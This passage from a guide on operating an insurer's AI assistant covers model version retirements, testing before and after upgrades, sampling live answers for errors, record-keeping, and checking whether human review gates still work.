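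If employees have no realistic way to check an assistant's answers, a rule that they must do so mainly determines whom the organisation blames. In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees, 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *It was the AI, not me* (2026). IBM also surveyed 1,500 heads of human resources, and 41% believed many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI.

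Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer, told the magazine that discipline is appropriate when a trained employee ignores a policy and sends an AI answer to a client without reviewing it. She distinguishes that employee from one who followed the policy, used judgment, double-checked and still made a mistake. Employers should have clear rules and training in place before they discipline anyone.

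This distinction is fair if the check was possible. The insurer should ask whether the agent had the right document, enough time and the authority to delay her answer. If 50 agents have made the same mistake, the insurer should look first at the document, the prompt or the screen, since all 50 are unlikely to have been careless in the same way.

An agent who doubts an answer needs the authority to disagree with the assistant, ask the helpdesk or call the customer back without a penalty in her performance figures. In the IBM survey, 76% of employees felt safe questioning AI recommendations where the head of human resources shared responsibility for deciding which decisions stay with people, compared with 43% where human resources only gave advice. Companies that share this responsibility with human resources may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain some of the gap.

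The insurer's rule could read: "Before you tell a customer what we will pay, open the clause and check the policy year, the conditions and the exceptions against her record. If you can't do this within a minute, tell her you will call back. We will not count the delay against you."

The software can record how often agents open the source clause for an answer. Opening it doesn't prove that they read it, and an experienced agent may already know a common clause. But if agents open the clause for only one answer in ten, the insurer should not count their checks as a safeguard when it decides which answers need a separate reviewer.

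## Keeping an approval valid after launch

An approval applies to the assistant as it was on the day of the decision. After that, owners edit documents, agents start asking about different things, and the supplier may replace the model. The Environment Agency says its permit assistant will automatically receive each stable new model the supplier releases. The agency plans periodic accuracy checks once the pilot ends, but does not describe any test after an upgrade.

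Yang and colleagues found that an update can make a model worse at meeting requirements that the prompt leaves out. A new model can therefore be better on average and still stop applying an important exception that the prompt doesn't mention, so the Agency is optimistic in expecting upgrades to bring only the supplier's improvements.

Accuracy can also fall when nobody has changed anything. Suppose 10% of the insurer's questions concern water damage, and the assistant gets 14% of those wrong but only 4% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 5%. If a cold snap raises water damage to 40% of questions, the overall error rate rises to 8%, and agents get 480 wrong answers a day instead of 300.

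### How long suppliers let a customer keep one model

The simplest protection against an unexpected upgrade is to fix the model version. The table summarises what OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*), Google, AWS (*Model lifecycle*) and Microsoft offered in 2026. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service for developers, and Copilot Studio is the Microsoft product that runs the Environment Agency's assistant.

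| Service | Can the customer fix a version? | Notice before retirement | What happens at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | At least six months for most models | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | Yes | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Google | Yes, unless the software uses a name that always points to the latest version | No minimum stated | Requests fail |
| AWS (Bedrock, newer models) | Yes | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail |
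| Microsoft (Azure) | Yes, usually for up to 18 months | At least 60 days | Automatic upgrade or failure, depending on the customer's setting |
| Microsoft (Copilot Studio) | Only partly | Varies | Automatic upgrade |

Notice of a model's retirement can be shorter than the general policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. Microsoft's June 2026 Azure schedule gives 12 months instead of 18 for GPT-5.5. The insurer should therefore expect to change models about once a year, even if it is happy with the one it has.

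Under the same schedule, GPT-4.1 was due to leave Azure on 14 October, six weeks after the Environment Agency published a record naming it as the assistant's model. Copilot Studio has its own timetable and can retire models much sooner. Microsoft says it retired GPT-4o there for most customers in October 2025, almost a year before the last version was due to leave Azure. Customers could keep the old model for another 30 days by switching on a setting. The Agency's assistant may already be using a different model from the one in its record.

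A customer has to follow the platform's retirement dates for a model, not the model maker's. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reproduces a Microsoft notice that Copilot Studio would begin moving agents from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to newer models on 30 May 2026. Customers had a month to test and could postpone the move once, by 30 days. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4.5 available on its own service until 30 November.

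Copilot Studio uses its default model when the chosen one is unavailable. The insurer's software should therefore record which model wrote each answer and alert the engineers if that model wasn't approved.

### Testing before an upgrade or after it

Two experts would need about six working days to mark the full release test described earlier. Testing before the upgrade would spare agents the 1,800 extra wrong answers they would get during those six days if the upgrade were already live and had doubled the error rate to 10%.

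Azure lets customers upgrade as soon as a new default version appears, wait until the old one expires, or refuse automatic upgrades. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default, so a customer who upgrades as soon as it appears may have only ten working days to prepare. After six days of marking, the insurer would have four left to correct the prompt and repeat the failed tests, which is tight but possible. A customer who refuses automatic upgrades has more time, but the assistant stops working on the retirement date if nobody has moved it off the old version.

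Testing a new model in advance can be awkward when data must stay in one region. On 31 March 2026, Azure moved standard regional deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered as a standard regional deployment. Before then, customers could have tested GPT-5.1 only on another type of deployment, perhaps with personal details removed from their questions.

*Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) recommends choosing each application's model upgrade setting according to its risk. High-risk applications would be upgraded manually after a formal test, important ones would upgrade when the old version expires, and low-risk ones would take each new default. This works well for a company with several separate assistants. But the insurer has one assistant that answers both trivial and high-risk questions, so it needs either the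 strictest setting for everything or a separate deployment for the high-risk questions.

A Microsoft employee gives seemingly opposite advice about another product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (tannerbriggs, 2025) advises customers against a new risk assessment after a model update, because updates do not change security, privacy settings or how Microsoft handles data. If that is right, the insurer's data protection staff can keep their existing assessment. The insurer still has reason to test accuracy, since the same post says that users may notice different reasoning and more fluent responses. Copilot may also send different questions to different models, so a customer can't assume that the version it approved will write every answer.

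When the supplier sets the date of a change and offers no preview, the insurer can only test afterwards. It should have its high-harm test questions ready to run on the first morning and send high-risk questions to the helpdesk until the results are in.

An old version kept as a fallback also needs maintenance. On Amazon Bedrock, customers who don't use a model for 15 days may lose access to it if it is due for retirement. Sending the fallback a few test questions every day should prevent this and would also show whether it still works.

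### Which changes need a new review

| Change | What can go wrong | Review before it goes live |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model omits an exception that the old one included | Full release test of both versions, then a limited release |
| System prompt | "Be brief" removes a condition | Full prompt procedure, including the release test |
| Search settings or embedding model | Familiar questions bring up different passages | Full release test, and a comparison of the passages found for high-harm questions |
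| New source | The document contradicts the right one or pushes it out of the top five | Document checklist, then test questions on the same subject |
| Edited source | A payment limit changes, but a published answer keeps the old one | Comparison of the two texts, and a check of every published answer that cites them |
| New user group | Trainees trust answers that experienced agents would question | New intake form and risk level, and test questions written by trainees |
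| Model judge | Scores rise because the new judge is more lenient | New comparison with experts' marks |
| No known change for a year | The test questions no longer resemble what agents ask | Fresh random questions, then the full release test |

The embedding model is easy to forget because it produces no text. Different embedding models produce numbers that are not comparable, so engineers have to rebuild the whole index when they replace one. Azure plans to retire three OpenAI embedding models on 15 April 2027, and Google plans to retire several of its own on 1 April. The insurer could have to retest every search in the same month that it introduces new policy wordings, and should reschedule one or the other.

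Suppliers also withdraw tools that customers use for approval. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its store for reusable prompts and its evaluation tools for 30 November 2026. An organisation that kept its only copies of approved prompts or test results there needed to move them. The insurer should keep its own copies of both.

### Sampling live answers

No pre-release test covers every question agents will ask, so experts also need to check some of the answers agents have received. Random and targeted samples of these answers serve different purposes.

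For the random sample, the software could draw ten answers each working day, or about 200 a month. Every answer must have the same chance of selection, including those that a reviewer approved. The experts also need the customer's policy year. Checking 200 answers at five minutes each takes about 17 hours.

If ten of the 200 answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. A sample this size can reveal a large rise in errors but not a small one, so the insurer should combine several months of results before judging gradual changes. After a model upgrade, it should instead check several hundred answers in the first week.

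A random sample is bad at finding rare faults. Suppose the assistant makes a particular serious mistake in one of every 1,000 answers, or six times a day. The chance that at least one example appears in a sample of 200 is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.18, or 18%

More than four times out of five, the experts would find no example of the mistake in a monthly sample. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to check about 3,000 answers, which would take 250 hours. Twelve monthly samples would give them a 91% chance, but by then the assistant could have made the mistake about 1,500 times.

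Targeting makes the search much easier. If 60 answers a day concern empty homes and all six mistakes are among them, one in ten of those answers is wrong. A sample of just 30 then has a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). The experts have to guess where to look, but the insurer's records offer plenty of clues:

- The question concerns a high-risk subject.
- The answer cites a document that somebody changed in the past week.
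- The agent asked the same thing three times in different words.
- The customer rang back within two weeks.
- The agent pressed "Report" or gave a thumbs down.

The insurer must not use the targeted sample to estimate the overall error rate. Three wrong answers among its 30 would not mean that 10% of all answers are wrong. If a manager mixed the two samples, the measured error rate would also rise whenever the experts got better at finding mistakes.

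The Environment Agency would have enough answers to sample. It expects about 150 staff to use its assistant and, for planning, assumes each will ask at most 94 questions every 30 days, or 14,100 in total. But it keeps transcripts for only about 30 days by default, so its experts would have to draw each month's sample before the software deletes the answers.

### What a thumbs-up measures

An agent who gives an answer a thumbs up usually means that it was quick, clear and easy to read aloud to the customer. She rarely knows whether it was correct, because she asked the question without knowing the answer.

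Suppose agents rate 600 answers a day, of which 5% are wrong. They give a thumbs up to 90% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, because most wrong answers look just as good. The approval rating is 89.5%. If the share of wrong answers doubles to 10%, the rating falls to 89%, a drop too small for anyone watching a dashboard to notice.

Ratings can improve as answers get worse. Agents who had complained about long answers might well have preferred the "be brief" version, even though it left out the refund exception.

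A thumbs down is more useful. In the same example, agents give a thumbs down to 57 correct answers and six wrong ones, so these answers are almost twice as likely to be wrong as the average answer. They are therefore worth including in the targeted sample. If the agent can add a reason, such as "too long" or "wrong amount", the experts can skip the complaints about style. The insurer can still report the approval rating, as long as it labels the figure "agent satisfaction" and reports the experts' error rate beside it.

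### What to record about each answer

If the customer with the burst pipe complains in 2027 that an agent told her she had no cover, the insurer will need a record like this to find out what happened.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and time | "Customer away 6 weeks, pipe burst, is she covered?", 3 June 2026, 10:42 |
| Passages supplied to the model | The clause on empty homes, with the 30-day limit |
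| Document versions | 2024 wording, third edition |
| Prompt version and search settings | System prompt 41, five passages |
| Model version | The supplier's full name for it, including any date |
| Answer as the agent saw it | "No, the limit is 30 days." |
| Approver, decision and time | No reviewer; the agent used the answer at 10:43 |

The passages show that the search returned the wrong policy and that the model quoted it correctly. Without them, engineers might spend a week rewriting a prompt that was not at fault. If a reviewer approved the answer, the record should also show what she could see at the time.

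The insurer should save the answer rather than rely on generating it again. The supplier may have retired the model by the time the customer complains, and even the same model can give a different answer to the same question. Engineers also have less control over this variation than they used to. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, and now recommends guiding the model through the prompt.

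Keeping every version need not take much space. Zeloni and colleagues save a snapshot of the test questions and settings behind each release decision, along with the snapshot's fingerprint. The insurer could likewise store each prompt and document version once, and put only its fingerprint in each answer's record.

It is harder to decide how long to keep the agents' questions, which may contain personal data even if nobody intended it. An agent asking for an exception may type that the customer was in hospital. British data protection law sets no fixed period but requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. However, a customer can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms, up to six years after the event. If the insurer deletes everything after 30 days, it will have little evidence to answer a later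 complaint.

The Environment Agency's record shows how easily an organisation can overlook what users type into an assistant. According to one part, the pilot processes no personal data and so does not need a full data protection assessment. Another part lists personal data typed by accident as a risk and describes an assessment of users' questions as pending. The Agency can also disable transcripts for highly sensitive work. This protects privacy, but it leaves no transcript of what the assistant said in the cases where somebody may most need one.

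As a compromise, the insurer could keep different records for different periods. It could keep the full record of every answer for 90 days, which gives the experts time to draw their samples and agents time to report mistakes. After that, it could keep full records only for high-risk questions and open complaints. The prompts, documents and test results contain no customer data, so it can keep them for six years or longer. The data protection staff should set the exact periods.

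Removing names from old questions helps, but removing every personal detail can make a record useless. "Can we pay if she was in hospital?" still makes sense without a name, but not if "in hospital" is removed too. Anything that goes into a permanent test set needs stricter treatment, because engineers and suppliers may see it. Zeloni and colleagues remove personal data before a real conversation can become a test case.

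The insurer should also limit who can read the records. If team leaders use them to count each agent's "stupid questions", agents will ask a public chatbot instead, and the insurer will have no record of those questions.

### Signs that a gate has become a formality

Reviewers can keep approving items for years after they have stopped reading them. The usual signs are an approval rate close to 100%, reviews that take seconds, no rejected items, and planted errors that nobody catches. Any of these except the last could have an innocent explanation.

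A reviewer may approve nearly every answer because the answers are good or because she isn't paying attention, and a simple calculation helps to tell which. If 5% of answers are wrong, as the experts' sample suggests, and she catches 60% of the wrong ones, she should reject about 3% of all answers. The chance that she rejects none of 50 answers is 22%, which is no cause for concern. The chance that she rejects none of 200 is only 0.2%, so if that happens, either the assistant is far better than the sample suggests or she isn't checking.

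Very short review times are also easy to interpret. At a normal reading speed, a 120-word answer takes about half a minute to read, without opening the policy. If the software records an approval after eight seconds, the reviewer can't have read all of it, unless she had seen the same answer before. Long times are weaker evidence, because she may have left the window open while doing something else. Thirty approvals in the last ten minutes of a shift are more informative than the average review time for the day.

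Planted errors give the clearest evidence that a reviewer has stopped looking, and as few as five can be enough. A reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time.

For prompts and documents, the insurer can check the approvers' comments and change requests. If no approver has requested a change in six months, or every comment is "OK", a member of the review board should go through ten recent approvals with the person who gave them. The conversation should start with the approver's workload. A reviewer whose load has risen from 20 answers an hour when reviews began to 60 now has one minute for each, and a more conscientious replacement would have no more time.

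### When to tighten, relax or remove a gate

The insurer should tighten a gate after any serious mistake the gate could have caught, and before any unfamiliar change, such as a new model or a new group of users. For example, it could send all answers on the affected subject to a reviewer for two weeks. It should set an end date for the tighter checks, because temporary checks tend to become permanent when nobody has the job of ending them.

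Whether to relax a gate depends on the mistakes it catches and what they would have cost. Suppose reviewers check 100 draft letters a day about repair allowances. Each check takes three minutes and costs £1, and a mistake typically costs £150 to put right.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts caught per day (60%) | Cost of each one caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | £33 |
| 2% | 1.2 | £83 |
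| 1% | 0.6 | £167 |

The gate is excellent value at a 5% error rate but costs more than it saves at 1%. The insurer has to be reasonably sure that the rate has fallen that far. If experts check 600 drafts and find six mistakes, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 2.2%. Near the upper end of that range, the gate would still save more than it costs.

A sensible next step would be to review a random half of the letters. This halves the cost and lets the insurer compare complaints about reviewed and unreviewed letters. If the error rate stays low for another few months, the insurer can remove the gate and spend some of the savings on the monthly samples. It must continue those samples, since it will no longer have reviewers at the gate who could notice the assistant getting worse.

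Some gates have to stay whatever the result of the calculation. An American brokerage can't drop a principal's approval of retail communications even if the last 600 were fine. The calculation also leaves out harm that money can't repair, so a low error rate alone should not end the review of answers about a flooded home with an elderly customer inside.

If a gate has become a formality, the insurer should either give the reviewers enough time to do the job or close the gate. If the insurer closes the gate, it must tell the agents that nobody else now checks those answers.
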